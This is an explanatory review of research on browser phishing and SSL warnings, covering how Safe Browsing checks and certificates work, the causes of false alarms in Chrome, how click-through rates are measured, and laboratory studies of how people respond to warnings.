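# Browser Phishing and SSL Warnings: Click-Through, Comprehension and What Carries Over to AI Agents' Permission Prompts

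## What the warnings are and how responses to them are counted

A browser warning is a page that a web browser shows in place of a website when opening the site might harm the user. Most of the research has been on two kinds. A phishing warning appears when the site's address is on a list of sites that imitate others in order to steal information. An SSL warning appears when the browser cannot verify that it has reached the requested site or cannot secure the connection to it. (SSL is the old name for the protocol now called TLS, but the research still uses it.) Users can usually override the warning and continue to the site. Since 2006, researchers have measured how often they do. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the first large field study, covered more than 25 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. The same question now applies to AI agents, which are programs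 that carry out tasks for a user, because they also stop and ask before they act.

Suppose a woman gets an email that appears to be from her bank, saying her account is locked. She follows the link. The address is on a list of known phishing sites, so her browser shows a warning instead of the page. The warning is meant to keep her from typing her password into a thief's login form.

A week later she is at an airport and types the bank's real address over the public Wi-Fi. A warning fills the window again, this time titled "Your connection is not private". Somebody on the network may be posing as the bank to read her statements or take over her account. This SSL warning is about a danger somewhere between her computer and the site, which may be honest, whereas the phishing warning was about the site itself.

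### What a certificate proves

*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, explains that a secure connection (the "https" at the start of an address) has to provide both secrecy and authentication. Encryption provides secrecy, which means that an eavesdropper can't read or alter the traffic. Authentication means that the machine at the other end belongs to the site the user meant to reach, such as their bank. Without it, encryption does little to protect the user, because an impostor could still read whatever the user sends.

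Browsers use certificates to authenticate sites. A certificate is a small file that ties a domain name, such as the bank's, to a public key, which is a number the browser needs to set up encryption with that site. A certificate authority signs the file, and the browser accepts the signature if it traces back to an authority on the browser's list.

An attacker at the airport could set up a Wi-Fi access point with nearly the same name as the real one, which the woman's laptop then joins. When she tries to open her bank's site, the attacker's machine answers. It needs a certificate for the bank's domain, but no trusted authority has signed one for him, so he presents one he made himself. The signature check fails, and the browser halts the connection and shows the warning. If she proceeds anyway, her browser encrypts everything with the attacker's key, and he can read it and pass it on to the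 bank so that nothing looks wrong. He also gets her session cookie, the token that keeps her logged in, which he can use to act as her at the bank. This is why Felt and colleagues stress that the data at risk include everything already in the account, not just what she types after the warning.

Felt and colleagues cite examples of such attacks. Syrian users saw SSL warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and SSL warnings alerted Chinese users to attacks on Google and the code-hosting site GitHub. But the same kind of warning appears when a site owner carelessly lets a certificate expire, and the browser usually cannot distinguish the two cases.

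None of this stops phishing, because the cheapest common type of certificate, the domain-validated one, proves only that a public key belongs to a domain. Aas (2015), who directed the parent organisation of the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, explained in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that such a certificate carries no information about who runs a site or whether it is safe. A thief who registers a domain that resembles the bank's owns that domain and can get a valid certificate for it. Netcraft, an internet security company, blocked phishing attacks on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates in the first three months of 2017. By 2023, nearly all phishing sites had valid certificates, according to Chrome's security team, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites*.

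Netcraft thought the scale of foreseeable misuse meant that certificate authorities should reconsider issuing certificates to phishers. Aas argued that an authority sees too little of a site's content to police it, that the content can change long after the certificate is issued, and that a phisher refused by a strict authority will go to a lax one. Let's Encrypt nonetheless checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019, and the job of policing sites now falls to the browser.

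### How a browser checks an address against the list

The list is Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome and Firefox both use. It also covers sites that spread malware, so malware warnings turn up beside phishing warnings in many of the studies. A browser cannot just ask Google about every address, because Google would then have a record of everything the user visits. Google's *Local List Mode*, part of the documentation for version 5 of the service, sets out a way around this:

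1. The browser derives several shorter expressions from the address. From login.example.com/bank/index.html it gets, among others, example.com/ and login.example.com/bank/, so a single entry on the list can cover a whole site or one folder.
2. It computes a hash of each expression with SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a string of 32 bytes.
3. It takes the first 4 bytes of each hash, the prefix.
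4. It looks for each prefix among the answers it has recently had from Google's server. If an unexpired answer contains the full hash, the address is unsafe and the check ends. If an unexpired answer covers the prefix but lacks the full hash, the browser drops that prefix.
5. It looks up the remaining prefixes in its own copy of the threat list and drops any that are missing from it. For most addresses nothing is left, and the page loads.
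6. It sends any surviving prefixes to the server, which returns the full hashes of known threats that begin with those 4 bytes, along with the type of threat.
7. If one of these matches a full hash from step 2, the address is unsafe and the browser shows a warning.

The second check, which uses the full hash, is necessary because a 4-byte prefix has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a harmless page can share its prefix with a phishing page. If the request in step 6 fails, the address counts as safe. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that a site is harmless.

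The larger weakness was the age of the local copy. Google (2024) reported that Chrome had refreshed it every 30 to 60 minutes, while most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes, so a phishing site could collect passwords and disappear between updates. Chrome's standard protection has since moved to real-time checks. In Google's *Real Time Mode*, the browser stores a list of sites that are probably benign, and an address on that list gets only the local check above. For any other address, the browser queries the server immediately unless a recent answer already covers it, and uses the local check if the server does not respond. Google's *Overview* describes the change as a move from allowing by default to checking by default. Chrome sends the prefixes through a relay operated by another company, Fastly, which has the user's network address but cannot read the prefixes. Google receives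 the prefixes without the address.

Even a real-time check finds only sites that Google has already confirmed as dangerous. The field studies of 2013 to 2015 predate real-time checks, so the people in them saw phishing warnings that depended on the slower local list.

### Icons, warnings and dead ends

Browsers also signal risk with passive indicators, such as a padlock or a "Not Secure" label beside the address, which leave the page usable and do not interrupt the user. A full-page warning replaces the page, and the user has to respond before continuing.

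On a plain HTTP connection, which has no certificate, an attacker can redirect the browser to a page of his choosing (Google, 2025). Chrome's "Not Secure" label appears only after the browser connects, and it cannot appear at all during a redirect that lasts a fraction of a second. So in October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that Chrome would by default ask for permission before connecting. It asks on the first visit to a public HTTP site and, once the user agrees, does not ask again unless two weeks pass without a visit. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such request in a given week, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026). Google could interrupt people this way because HTTPS had become almost universal.

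Users cannot bypass some full-page warnings. Akhawe and Felt's general rule is that browsers show an error that users cannot bypass when an attack is certain, and a warning that they can bypass when a false alarm is possible. For SSL, however, the deciding factor is often a policy that the site's owner has chosen.

*HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, the 2012 standard by Hodges, defines the main such policy. A site sends a short instruction over a secure connection that has no errors, and the browser stores the site's name for as long as the instruction specifies. During that time, the browser converts every insecure link to the site into a secure one and ends the connection on any certificate error. It therefore blocks the user as firmly for an expired certificate as for an attack, even if it has no more evidence than usual that anything is wrong.

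HSTS does not let users click through warnings because, Hodges writes, that would be "a recipe for a man-in-the-middle attack". He also says that HSTS does not prevent phishing. A browser that has never visited a site has not yet received its HSTS instruction. Browser makers partly address this by shipping a preloaded list of HSTS sites.

With certificate pinning, the browser records which keys or certificates a site may use and rejects any others, even those signed by a trusted authority. A mailing-list message in IETF's *User interactivity requirements* (2014) quotes the draft pinning standard as requiring the browser to end a faulty connection "without allowing the user to proceed anyway". Its sender objected that the draft claimed the HSTS standard as precedent, although the "no user recourse" section of that standard is only advice. In 2013, Chrome users could not click through SSL warnings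 on preloaded and pinned sites, which included Google, PayPal and Twitter.

### Counting what people do

The unit of measurement is the impression: one showing of one warning to one user. From impressions come two rates.

Click-through rate = impressions after which the user proceeds to the site ÷ all impressions of the bypassable warning × 100%

Adherence rate = 100% − click-through rate

If a browser shows a warning 200 times and users proceed 50 times, the click-through rate is 25% and the adherence rate is 75%. Where a warning takes several clicks to bypass, Akhawe and Felt count a click-through only if the user completes them all. Any other response (clicking the button back to safety, closing the window, entering a new address) counts as leaving.

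The choice of unit affects the click-through rate. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who comes across two sites with faulty certificates. She leaves one and visits the other nine times despite the warning, and she does the same in Firefox and Chrome. In 2013, Firefox by default saved a user's decision to proceed, so it showed her two warnings, of which she clicked through one (50%). Chrome did not save the decision, so it showed her ten warnings, of which she clicked through nine (90%).

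The click-through rate leaves out warnings that nobody can bypass, which can make a safer browser look worse. Suppose that of 100 SSL warnings, 20 concern sites such as PayPal, where everyone turns back, and that users proceed after 56 of the other 80. The click-through rate is 56%. If the browser then forbids any bypass on those 20, the same 56 visits go ahead, but the rate becomes 56 out of 80, or 70%. These numbers are invented, but in the 2013 study a fifth of Chrome's SSL warnings did allow no bypass, compared with 1% of Firefox's.

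A click-through rate also cannot show whether a warning was correct or why a user responded as they did. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings in their experiment came from real attacks and which were false alarms, so they could not say whether people were more careful when the attack was real. Akhawe and Felt point out that a user who proceeds may have ignored the warning without reading or understanding it, or may have read it, judged it a false alarm and made an informed decision. The rate counts both users the same way. Similarly, a user who could not find the link to proceed and opened the site in another browser counts as having adhered to the warning.

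### What the rate ought to be

Akhawe and Felt put the ideal click-through rate for phishing and malware warnings close to 0%, because false alarms on the Safe Browsing list are rare enough to neglect. They also put it at 0% for SSL warnings during real attacks. The ideal rate for SSL warnings that are false alarms is disputed, and they set out two views of it.

On one view, the ideal click-through rate is still 0%. If visitors turn back at every certificate error, the owner of a badly configured site loses traffic and has a reason to get a valid certificate. But users then miss harmless pages, and the incentive only works for errors the site's owner can fix. Some false alarms have other causes, such as the login screen of a Wi-Fi network.

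On the other view, the ideal click-through rate is 100%, because a good warning would give users enough information to recognise a false alarm and dismiss it. The browser itself usually cannot tell a false alarm from a real attack, but users may be able to, because they have information that the browser lacks. For example, a user may know that she is on airport Wi-Fi and that her bank's site has always worked before, which are both reasons to take the warning seriously.

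What a click-through rate means depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose users see 100 SSL warnings, 90 of them false alarms, and proceed after 70. Under the 0% standard, all 70 click-throughs are failures. Under the other standard, users should have proceeded after the 90 false alarms and stopped at the 10 real attacks. They therefore gave up at least 20 harmless visits, and the 70 click-throughs may include anywhere from none to all 10 of the attacks.

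Akhawe and Felt set a target click-through rate of 0% for all SSL warnings and leave it to the browser to keep false alarms rare. Felt and colleagues would rather have users understand the threat and decide for themselves, with adherence as the fallback where understanding fails. However, browser statistics measure only adherence, so a warning that scares someone away from a harmless site counts as a success.

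## What sets off a warning, and how often it is a false alarm

Google lists a phishing site only after confirming that it is dangerous, so a phishing warning is rarely a false alarm, but it can appear after the site has already collected passwords. An SSL warning appears before the page loads, but any failed check on the certificate triggers it, and usually there is no attack.

### How late the phishing list is

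*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) timed large phishing attacks from the first victim to the last. Its data covered more than 4.8 million victims, meaning people who visited a phishing site. The average attack lasted 21 hours. Anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first victim's visit, and browser warnings took seven more hours to reach their peak. On these averages, warnings worked at full strength for only the last five hours of an attack. The share of victims who visited too early for a warning may differ from the share of hours, depending on when most people visited.

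Every click-through rate for phishing warnings leaves out people who visited a site before the browser began warning about it, because the rate counts only warnings that were shown. If a browser warned only the second half of a site's visitors and all of them turned back, the click-through rate would be 0%, even though the first half had reached the site.

Google said in 2024 that most unsafe sites exist for less than 10 minutes, while Oest and colleagues found that the average attack lasted 21 hours. These can both be true, because a few long attacks can raise an average a great deal, and because Google was describing how long sites exist, whereas Oest and colleagues timed visits from victims. Real-time checks don't protect people who visit a site in the hours before anyone detects it.

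Google can also cover more sites by warning on weaker evidence, but this causes more false alarms. In October 2026, Chrome began to do this for users of Enhanced Protection, an optional stricter mode of Safe Browsing. When Google considers a site merely suspicious, Chrome now shows a pop-up over a darkened page, and the user can mark the site as safe, according to the news site Infobae's *Google lanza en Chrome alerta que distingue sitios “sospechosos”* (2026). Google calls this a low-confidence verdict, which may well be wrong. It keeps the red full-page warning for sites it confidently judges dangerous. Jasika Bawa, a product manager for Chrome, said that adapting the design in this way lets Google safely show more warnings.

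Google also uses its AI model Gemini to check the text of some pages for signs of a scam, such as the brand a page imitates, and combines the result with the domain's reputation. Google claims that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer than the standard mode, but that figure covers several kinds of scam and does not measure the new pop-up's effect separately. Akhawe and Felt's target for phishing warnings, a click-through rate near 0%, is too strict for a pop-up that Google expects to be wrong some of the time.

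### Where Chrome's certificate errors came from

SSL warnings were usually false alarms. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) estimated that Chrome showed hundreds of millions of these false alarms a month, and investigated their causes. It used error reports from users who had ticked a box on the warning page to send them to Google. Each report contained the site's name, the certificates Chrome had received, the failed check and the time on the user's clock. The main sample held 361 million reports from April 2016 to March 2017. Google did not link reports from the same person, so someone whose computer caused a warning on every site was counted many times.

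Security experts worked through more than 2,000 reports by hand and then wrote rules to classify the rest:

1. If Googlebot, the program that Google uses to crawl the web, had met the same error on the site in the past 30 days, they blamed the server. Googlebot runs on a properly configured machine and network, so the fault had to be the site's.
2. If the user's browser could not trace the certificate to a trusted authority but Googlebot could, they tried again with only the certificates that the server had sent to Googlebot. If this failed, the server had left one out.
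3. If the browser had rejected a certificate's dates, but those dates were valid by Google's own clock, they blamed the user's clock.
4. If the certificate carried the name of a known network filter or matched a known Wi-Fi login page, they blamed the network.

Using these rules, the team found a cause for 62.8% of the reports. Servers accounted for 31.2% of all reports, and users' devices and networks for 31.6%. The team then examined 100 of the unclassified reports by hand. They traced 37 to servers, 44 to networks and 7 to devices, and could not explain the other 12.

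Applying those proportions to all the errors the rules had missed brings the totals to about 45% for servers and 51% for devices and networks. Acer and colleagues conclude that devices and networks caused more than half of the errors. Their share is only slightly above half, and the estimate rests partly on 100 reports, but the true share may be higher because a Wi-Fi login page often blocks the report as well as the site.

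On these figures, losing visitors could push site owners to fix only about half of the errors.

The causes differed greatly between operating systems. The table gives the share of reports from each system that had a given cause.

| Cause | Windows | Mac | ChromeOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server left out a certificate | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 35.8% |
| Server's certificate has no trusted issuer | 6.1% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
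| Server's certificate is for another name | 11.7% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Server's certificate is out of date | 4.2% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Device's clock is wrong | 33.5% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| Wi-Fi login page | 0.9% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Network filter's certificate is not installed | 6.6% | 3.3% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

Some server errors come from neglect. In 57% of the reports about out-of-date certificates, the certificate had expired less than 30 days earlier. Other errors are deliberate. In a survey of 755 web developers that Acer and colleagues cite, two-thirds said they had knowingly used a certificate that browsers would reject, for reasons such as cost or because the site was only for testing. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites that produced the most reports of server errors. The team worried that these errors train people to click through warnings on important sites, such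 as those for paying taxes.

A wrong clock can set off a warning because a certificate is valid only between two dates. Nearly all the wrong clocks were slow, so new certificates appeared not yet valid. When Google introduced newly issued certificates at short notice in September 2016, errors on Windows jumped. The team did not know why so many clocks were wrong, but suspected failing batteries, malware and people setting their clocks back to get around software licences.

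Security software also set off warnings. Antivirus programs often intercept secure connections to look for malware, and they install their own certificate so that the browser accepts the interception. In 2015, Avast's program dated that certificate by the computer's clock. If the clock was wrong at installation and the user later corrected it, the certificate could have expired, and every secure site then produced a warning. Acer and colleagues estimated that this bug caused 1.5 million warnings a week until Avast fixed it.

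The hardest cases come from networks that really do intercept the user's connection. At a hotel, the Wi-Fi system intercepts a guest's request for her bank and answers with its own login page, whose certificate names the hotel's system. A school or office may run a filter that decrypts all traffic, and a device without the filter's certificate will reject every connection. These warnings are false alarms only because the interceptor means no harm, which the browser cannot check.

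### How Chrome removed some of the false alarms

The most successful fix was for missing certificates on Android. A site's certificate usually traces back to a trusted authority through one or more intermediate certificates, which the server should send along with its own. In 87.3% of these errors, the server sent only its own certificate. Windows and Mac computers download the missing certificates automatically, but Android did not, so the same site worked on a laptop and failed on a phone. Chrome 58 began downloading them itself, without users having to read or decide anything. By August 2017, the share of Android certificate errors with this cause had fallen from 36% to 3.0%.

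Chrome replaced the SSL warning for wrong clocks with a page that tells the user to correct the time. The page has no link to proceed, because an attacker could otherwise imitate a clock error to get a less frightening message. At first, Chrome compared the clock with the date Google built that version of the browser, which caught 68% of cases. In May 2017, Chrome began getting the correct time from a Google server, a method that had raised detection to 96% in a trial.

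In 53% of the reports from the clock page, the user had changed the clock by at least six hours before leaving the warning. With the ordinary SSL warning, only 3.9% of users with a wrong clock did so. Acer and colleagues take this as evidence that specific instructions help more than a general warning. That is probably right, but the comparison was not a randomised experiment. The people who saw the clock page had clocks that were wrong enough for the first method to detect, and they may have had other signs that something was wrong.

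Wi-Fi login pages were harder to recognise. Chrome sends a test request to an address whose normal response it knows, and a different response suggests that a login page has intercepted the request. When the team checked 100 such detections, 34 were wrong, mostly because of home routers and office equipment. The test also missed 30.1% of the login pages the team had identified from their certificates, partly because many networks respond too slowly. Google therefore began testing a list of known login-page certificates in Chrome, which the team expected to nearly double the detection rate.

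A smaller fix dealt with sites whose certificate covers example.com but not www.example.com, or the reverse. Chrome tries the other address and sends the user there if it works. This resolved 1.8% of name-mismatch errors.

The team expected these changes together to replace about 25% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Some of the affected users are still interrupted, but the message now describes the actual problem.

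### How likely an attack is after a warning

Google cannot tell from its reports how many warnings came from real attacks, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report. Invented numbers can still show the effect of false alarms.

Suppose that Chrome makes 1,000,000 secure connections and that attackers intercept 10 of them. Every attack sets off an SSL warning, and so do 1% of the connections without an attack. Bayes' theorem gives the chance of an attack once a warning has appeared:

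P(attack | warning) = P(warning | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(warning)

The chance of an attack on any one connection is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.00001. The chance of a warning is the sum of the two ways to get one:

P(warning) = (1 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01001

P(attack | warning) ≈ 0.00001 ÷ 0.01001 ≈ 0.1%

Of about 10,010 warnings, 10 are caused by attacks, so a user who assumes that a warning is a false alarm will be right 999 times in 1,000.

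Now suppose that the browser's makers remove 90% of the false alarms and leave every warning about an attack in place. The false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%:

P(attack | warning) ≈ 0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%

A warning is now ten times as likely to signal an attack, but it is still wrong 99 times in 100. With the same invented numbers, the 25% cut in false alarms that Acer and colleagues expected would raise the chance of an attack only from 0.10% to 0.13%. The browser would have to eliminate 99.9% of its false alarms for a warning to be right half the time. Attacks are so rare in this example that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false warnings than correct ones.

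When attacks are rare, people can learn from experience that the warnings are usually wrong, and Acer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who believed this paid less attention to them. Proceeding is still not sensible, because a stolen bank login does far more harm than a missed page. Removing false alarms helps only if attacks still produce warnings, so the team was wary of any fix that an attacker could exploit by making an attack look like a misconfiguration.

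### Warnings that need no failed check

Chrome's new default warning before public HTTP sites can appear without a failed certificate or any evidence of an attack, so it is a false alarm whenever no attacker is present. Google has limited the number of these warnings by choosing carefully when to show them.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced the plan to warn users about non-HTTPS sites a year in advance. HTTPS had grown from 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then largely levelled off. The remaining few per cent still amounted to a great many visits. Warning on every one would have interrupted people at about 1 page load in 50, so Chrome omits the warning for sites the user visits regularly.

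It also exempts private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, which many people use to reach their home router. Certificate authorities can't vouch for these addresses because many networks reuse them, and an attacker would have to be on the same local network to exploit the exemption. Private addresses accounted for much of the remaining insecure traffic. On Linux, the share of page loads using HTTPS rises from 84% to nearly 97% when only public sites are counted.

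In a trial with a small percentage of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. DeBlasio and colleagues report that Google turned the warning on for Enhanced Protection users before the full release in October 2026. Help Net Security quotes early figures from the full release that are lower than the trial's upper range, with less than 1% of desktop users seeing three or more warnings in a week and even lower rates on phones. Users can turn the setting off.

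Some site owners object too. One blogger complained in Scripting News (2026) that Chrome now puts the warning in front of a piece he published in 2000. He conceded that the wording is strictly true, but said it leaves out that the site itself is secure. His complaint is fair in that a visitor may take the warning as a judgement on the site. But a secure server cannot protect a page on its way to the reader, so an attacker could replace even a harmless old post with malware.

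Browser makers also create false alarms when they retire old cryptography. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* gives 15 March 2027 as the date Google plans to have Chrome start rejecting certificates that depend on an authority's ECDSA P-256 key, as part of a move to methods that can withstand quantum computers. Visitors to any site that has not replaced such a certificate will get a full-page warning, even though nothing about the site or the network changed that day.

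Chrome's earlier retirement of SHA-1, an outdated hash function, gives some idea of what to expect. Chrome stopped accepting certificates signed with SHA-1 in early 2017. Acer and colleagues found that these certificates caused 9.4% of all error reports in February and March of that year, and 2.7% by June.

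## From ignored icons to full-page warnings: the laboratory studies

In the mid-2000s, browsers mostly signalled danger without stopping anyone. They showed a padlock or coloured the address bar, and when a certificate failed a check they opened a small box with an OK button. Between 2006 and 2011, researchers ran laboratory studies to test whether these signals worked. By the time Akhawe and Felt surveyed the studies in 2013, browser makers had dropped or changed most of the warnings tested, often in response to the researchers' criticisms.

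### Signals that people missed

For *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 university students and staff to judge whether websites were real or fake. Seven sites were real and twelve were imitations. The participants got about 40% of their answers wrong, even though they knew they were looking for fakes and so had more reason to check than someone browsing at home. The five participants who looked only at the content of the page, and never at the address bar, had the five lowest scores.

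The best imitation copied the home page of Bank of the West and used the address bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants. One of them was a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, who used all the indicators the browser offered. Two participants mentioned an animated bear on the page, which they thought would have taken a lot of effort to copy.

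Firefox at that time turned the address bar yellow on secure pages. Seventeen participants did not notice, and one who did thought the colour was part of the website's design. Some people trusted a padlock inside the page more than the browser's own padlock, although anyone who builds a page can include a picture of a padlock.

The twentieth site, always shown last, triggered a certificate warning in a small box, with the option to accept the certificate for that session preselected. Fifteen of the 22 participants clicked OK immediately without reading it. Afterwards, only one person could explain the choice he had made, and another thought he had agreed to cookies.

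Akhawe and Felt report that Dhamija and colleagues considered their click-through rate of 15 out of 22 (68%) a low estimate, because the participants had been told to look out for fakes. That is a fair point about attention, but the participants were not risking their own money by opening the site, and they had just opened 19 others at the researchers' request. Both facts could have made them click more freely than they would at home.

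People who aren't trying to spot fake sites seem to look at the indicators even less. According to Akhawe and Felt, Whalen and Inkpen ran an eye-tracking experiment in which they asked 16 people to browse normally, and none looked at the padlock, the "https" in the address or the certificate.

Software makers had meanwhile begun to offer toolbars that displayed a warning when a site looked like phishing. In *Do Security Toolbars Actually Prevent Phishing Attacks?*, Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006) sent phishing attacks to 30 people who were playing a role while using such toolbars. According to Akhawe and Felt, 20 of the 30 fell for at least one attack. Many participants had not noticed the toolbar. Others saw its warning but did not believe it because the site looked trustworthy.

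Wu and colleagues then tried a warning box that people had to answer before continuing. None of the ten participants gave their login details to a fake PayPal page, but four fell for an attack on a shopping wish-list site. The results suggested that interrupting people might help, but ten people are too few to show how well the box worked, and the experiment differed from the toolbar test.

### An experiment disguised as shopping

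Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared warnings that interrupted users with one that barely did. They recruited people around Pittsburgh, telling them the study was about online shopping so that they wouldn't be thinking about security. Each participant used their own email account and credit card to buy a box of paper clips from Amazon and a cheap electronic item from eBay. The researchers paid each participant $35, which covered the purchases.

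After each purchase, the participant answered questions about shopping while the experimenter sent a phishing email that appeared to come from the same shop. The Amazon message said the order would be cancelled unless the recipient followed a link. The experimenter then told the participant to check that the order had gone through. The links led to imitation login pages at addresses such as ebay-login.net, and the researchers had arranged for the browsers to treat these pages as known phishing sites.

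What happened next depended on the browser:

- Firefox 2 dimmed the page and laid a warning over it, with a choice between leaving and continuing.
- Internet Explorer 7's active warning replaced the page and recommended closing it.
- Internet Explorer 7's passive warning was a small box that the user could only dismiss. It gave no recommendation.
- A control group used older browsers, which showed no warning.

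Participants followed the link in 94 of the 106 emails that reached an inbox. The table shows how many people in each group then typed personal information into at least one fake site.

| Warning | People | Followed a phishing link | Gave information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 0 (0%) |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 9 (45%) |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
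| None | 10 | 9 | 9 (90%) |

The click-through rates may have been higher than these percentages, because someone could click through the warning, look at the site and then leave without typing anything.

The passive warning did no measurable good. It could take up to five seconds to appear, and if the user had begun typing by then, the keystrokes dismissed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once, two of them on both sites. Microsoft used this warning for sites it only suspected of phishing, as Google now uses Chrome's pop-up.

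Both active warnings stopped the user, so that doesn't explain the gap between them. Half of the people shown Internet Explorer's warning said they recognised it, compared with a fifth of those shown Firefox's. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired and self-signed certificates, and several participants said they had seen such warnings on sites they trusted. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those". Another noticed that the page had an option to continue and "figured it couldn't be that bad". People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it in full and more likely to ignore it.

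Firefox's warning looked like nothing else in the browser. Only 13 of the 20 people who saw it read it completely, but 19 understood the choices it gave them. For Internet Explorer's active warning, 12 of 19 people understood their choices.

A warning could also protect people who misunderstood it completely. Two Internet Explorer users closed the window as soon as the warning appeared, went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times before concluding that the website was broken. Egelman and colleagues call this failing safely, meaning that a user who ignores the text still doesn't reach the site. Firefox's warning did not fail safely, because clicking the X in its corner opened the phishing page. Firefox still had the better result, so failing safely cannot explain the difference between the two browsers.

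Most participants had little idea how the attack worked, but a good warning kept some people off a fake site even though they still trusted the email that sent them there. Of the people who heeded a warning, 32% thought their order would now be cancelled, because they still believed the email came from the shop. When the researchers asked 25 people how the fraudulent links had reached them, only three realised that somebody unconnected with Amazon or eBay had sent the messages.

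The experiment has two weaknesses that bear on the comparison. Egelman and colleagues assigned people to groups by the browser they already used, so Firefox users may have differed from the others in some way. The researchers checked for this and found no significant differences in age, sex, time online or amount of email, and each active-warning group had seven people with no technical experience. The groups were also small. If Firefox's warning really failed 14% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures among 20 people would be:

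(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

A result of 0 out of 20 is consistent with a warning that fails for about one person in ten, but not with one that fails for half. The difference between the two browsers' active warnings is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0004).

Egelman and colleagues recommended that a phishing warning interrupt users, offer clear choices and keep them off the site until they have read the warning. It should also look different from less serious warnings and hide or distort the phishing page, because people who could see the page trusted its appearance. By 2013, Chrome and Firefox both replaced the whole page with a warning that had a button for leaving. Chrome users had to open an "Advanced" section before continuing to the site. Browser makers did not follow every recommendation. Both browsers' phishing warnings still closely resembled their malware warnings, though malware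 is at least comparably dangerous.

### SSL warnings at a bank and a library

Sunshine and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, ran a laboratory experiment on SSL warnings, which are far more often false alarms than phishing warnings are. They had 100 people look up information on websites, including their bank's and a university library's, and showed them an SSL warning on the way. Akhawe and Felt give these click-through rates for the three browsers:

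| Warning | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

In an online survey of 409 people beforehand, fewer than half had said they would continue.

Click-through was only five to ten percentage points lower at the bank than at the library catalogue, although a bank login is worth far more to a thief. The browser made more difference. Firefox 2 showed a small box like the one in Dhamija's experiment, and Internet Explorer 7 showed a full-page warning that took one click to pass. Firefox 3's warning closely resembled its 2013 successor, which took three clicks to pass and opened a second box partway through.

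Those extra steps may have made people reconsider, or some people who wanted to continue may have been unable to complete them. The poor result for Internet Explorer 7 shows that filling the window with a warning is not enough, at least in a laboratory where people have a task to finish.

Sunshine and colleagues also tested two designs of their own, a single-page warning and one that first asked what kind of site the user was trying to reach. They reported that their designs did better than the existing warnings but that far too many people still proceeded. They concluded that browsers might do better to show fewer SSL warnings, by blocking unsafe connections outright and staying silent when there was no danger. Chrome's later fixes for false alarms and the HSTS policy each do part of this.

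### How the laboratory affected people

Participants in all these experiments worked on someone else's premises, usually on someone else's computer. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, set out to measure how much the setting changes behaviour. Their 67 participants, nearly all students, were customers of one bank. Each completed online banking tasks alone in a Harvard classroom. Nineteen played a doctor with a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor but were also told that he wanted to protect his password. The remaining 28 used their own accounts.

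A program on each laptop altered what people saw as they logged in for successive tasks:

1. It removed the signs of a secure connection, such as "https" in the address.
2. It removed the picture that the customer had chosen when signing up, which the bank displayed above the password box to prove that the site was real.
3. It replaced the password page with Internet Explorer 7's SSL warning.

The connection to the bank was secure throughout. The researchers allowed themselves to deceive people only by making them think they were less safe than they were.

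Every participant still entered a password when the signs of a secure connection disappeared. When the picture disappeared, 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered theirs. Patrick (2007) noted in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* that a draft of the study was already attracting attention from *Wired* and *Computerworld* in March 2007, two months before the conference. Akhawe and Felt trace the security field's belief in the "oblivious" user to laboratory studies like this one.

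The full-page warning stopped many more people. Akhawe and Felt report that 53% of the 57 people who reached it clicked through. Only 36% of those using their own accounts did, so roughly two-thirds of the role-players must have. The difference was statistically significant. Someone playing a doctor with a made-up password has nothing to lose by typing it in, so role-playing experiments, such as Wu's toolbar test, probably make people look more careless than they are.

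Because the study used real accounts, three people refused to sign the consent form, worried about revealing their banking data. Egelman and colleagues pointed out that this could have biased the sample by removing the most cautious customers. The study also presented the three changes in the same order to everyone. Participants had already had two chances to become suspicious by the time they saw the warning page, so the experiment cannot show how much more effective the page was than the missing picture.

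Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011), in *On the Challenges in Usable Security Lab Studies*, repeated Sunshine's experiment with a more representative sample. On a bank's website, 80% of participants clicked through Firefox 3.5's SSL warning and 72% clicked through Internet Explorer 7's. More than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to proceed, some because they felt safe there and others because they wanted to complete the assigned task. LERSSE's *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), a post from the group that ran the replication, says the researchers had not been looking for this effect. They noticed it because participants' actions differed so much from what the participants said they would do in everyday life.

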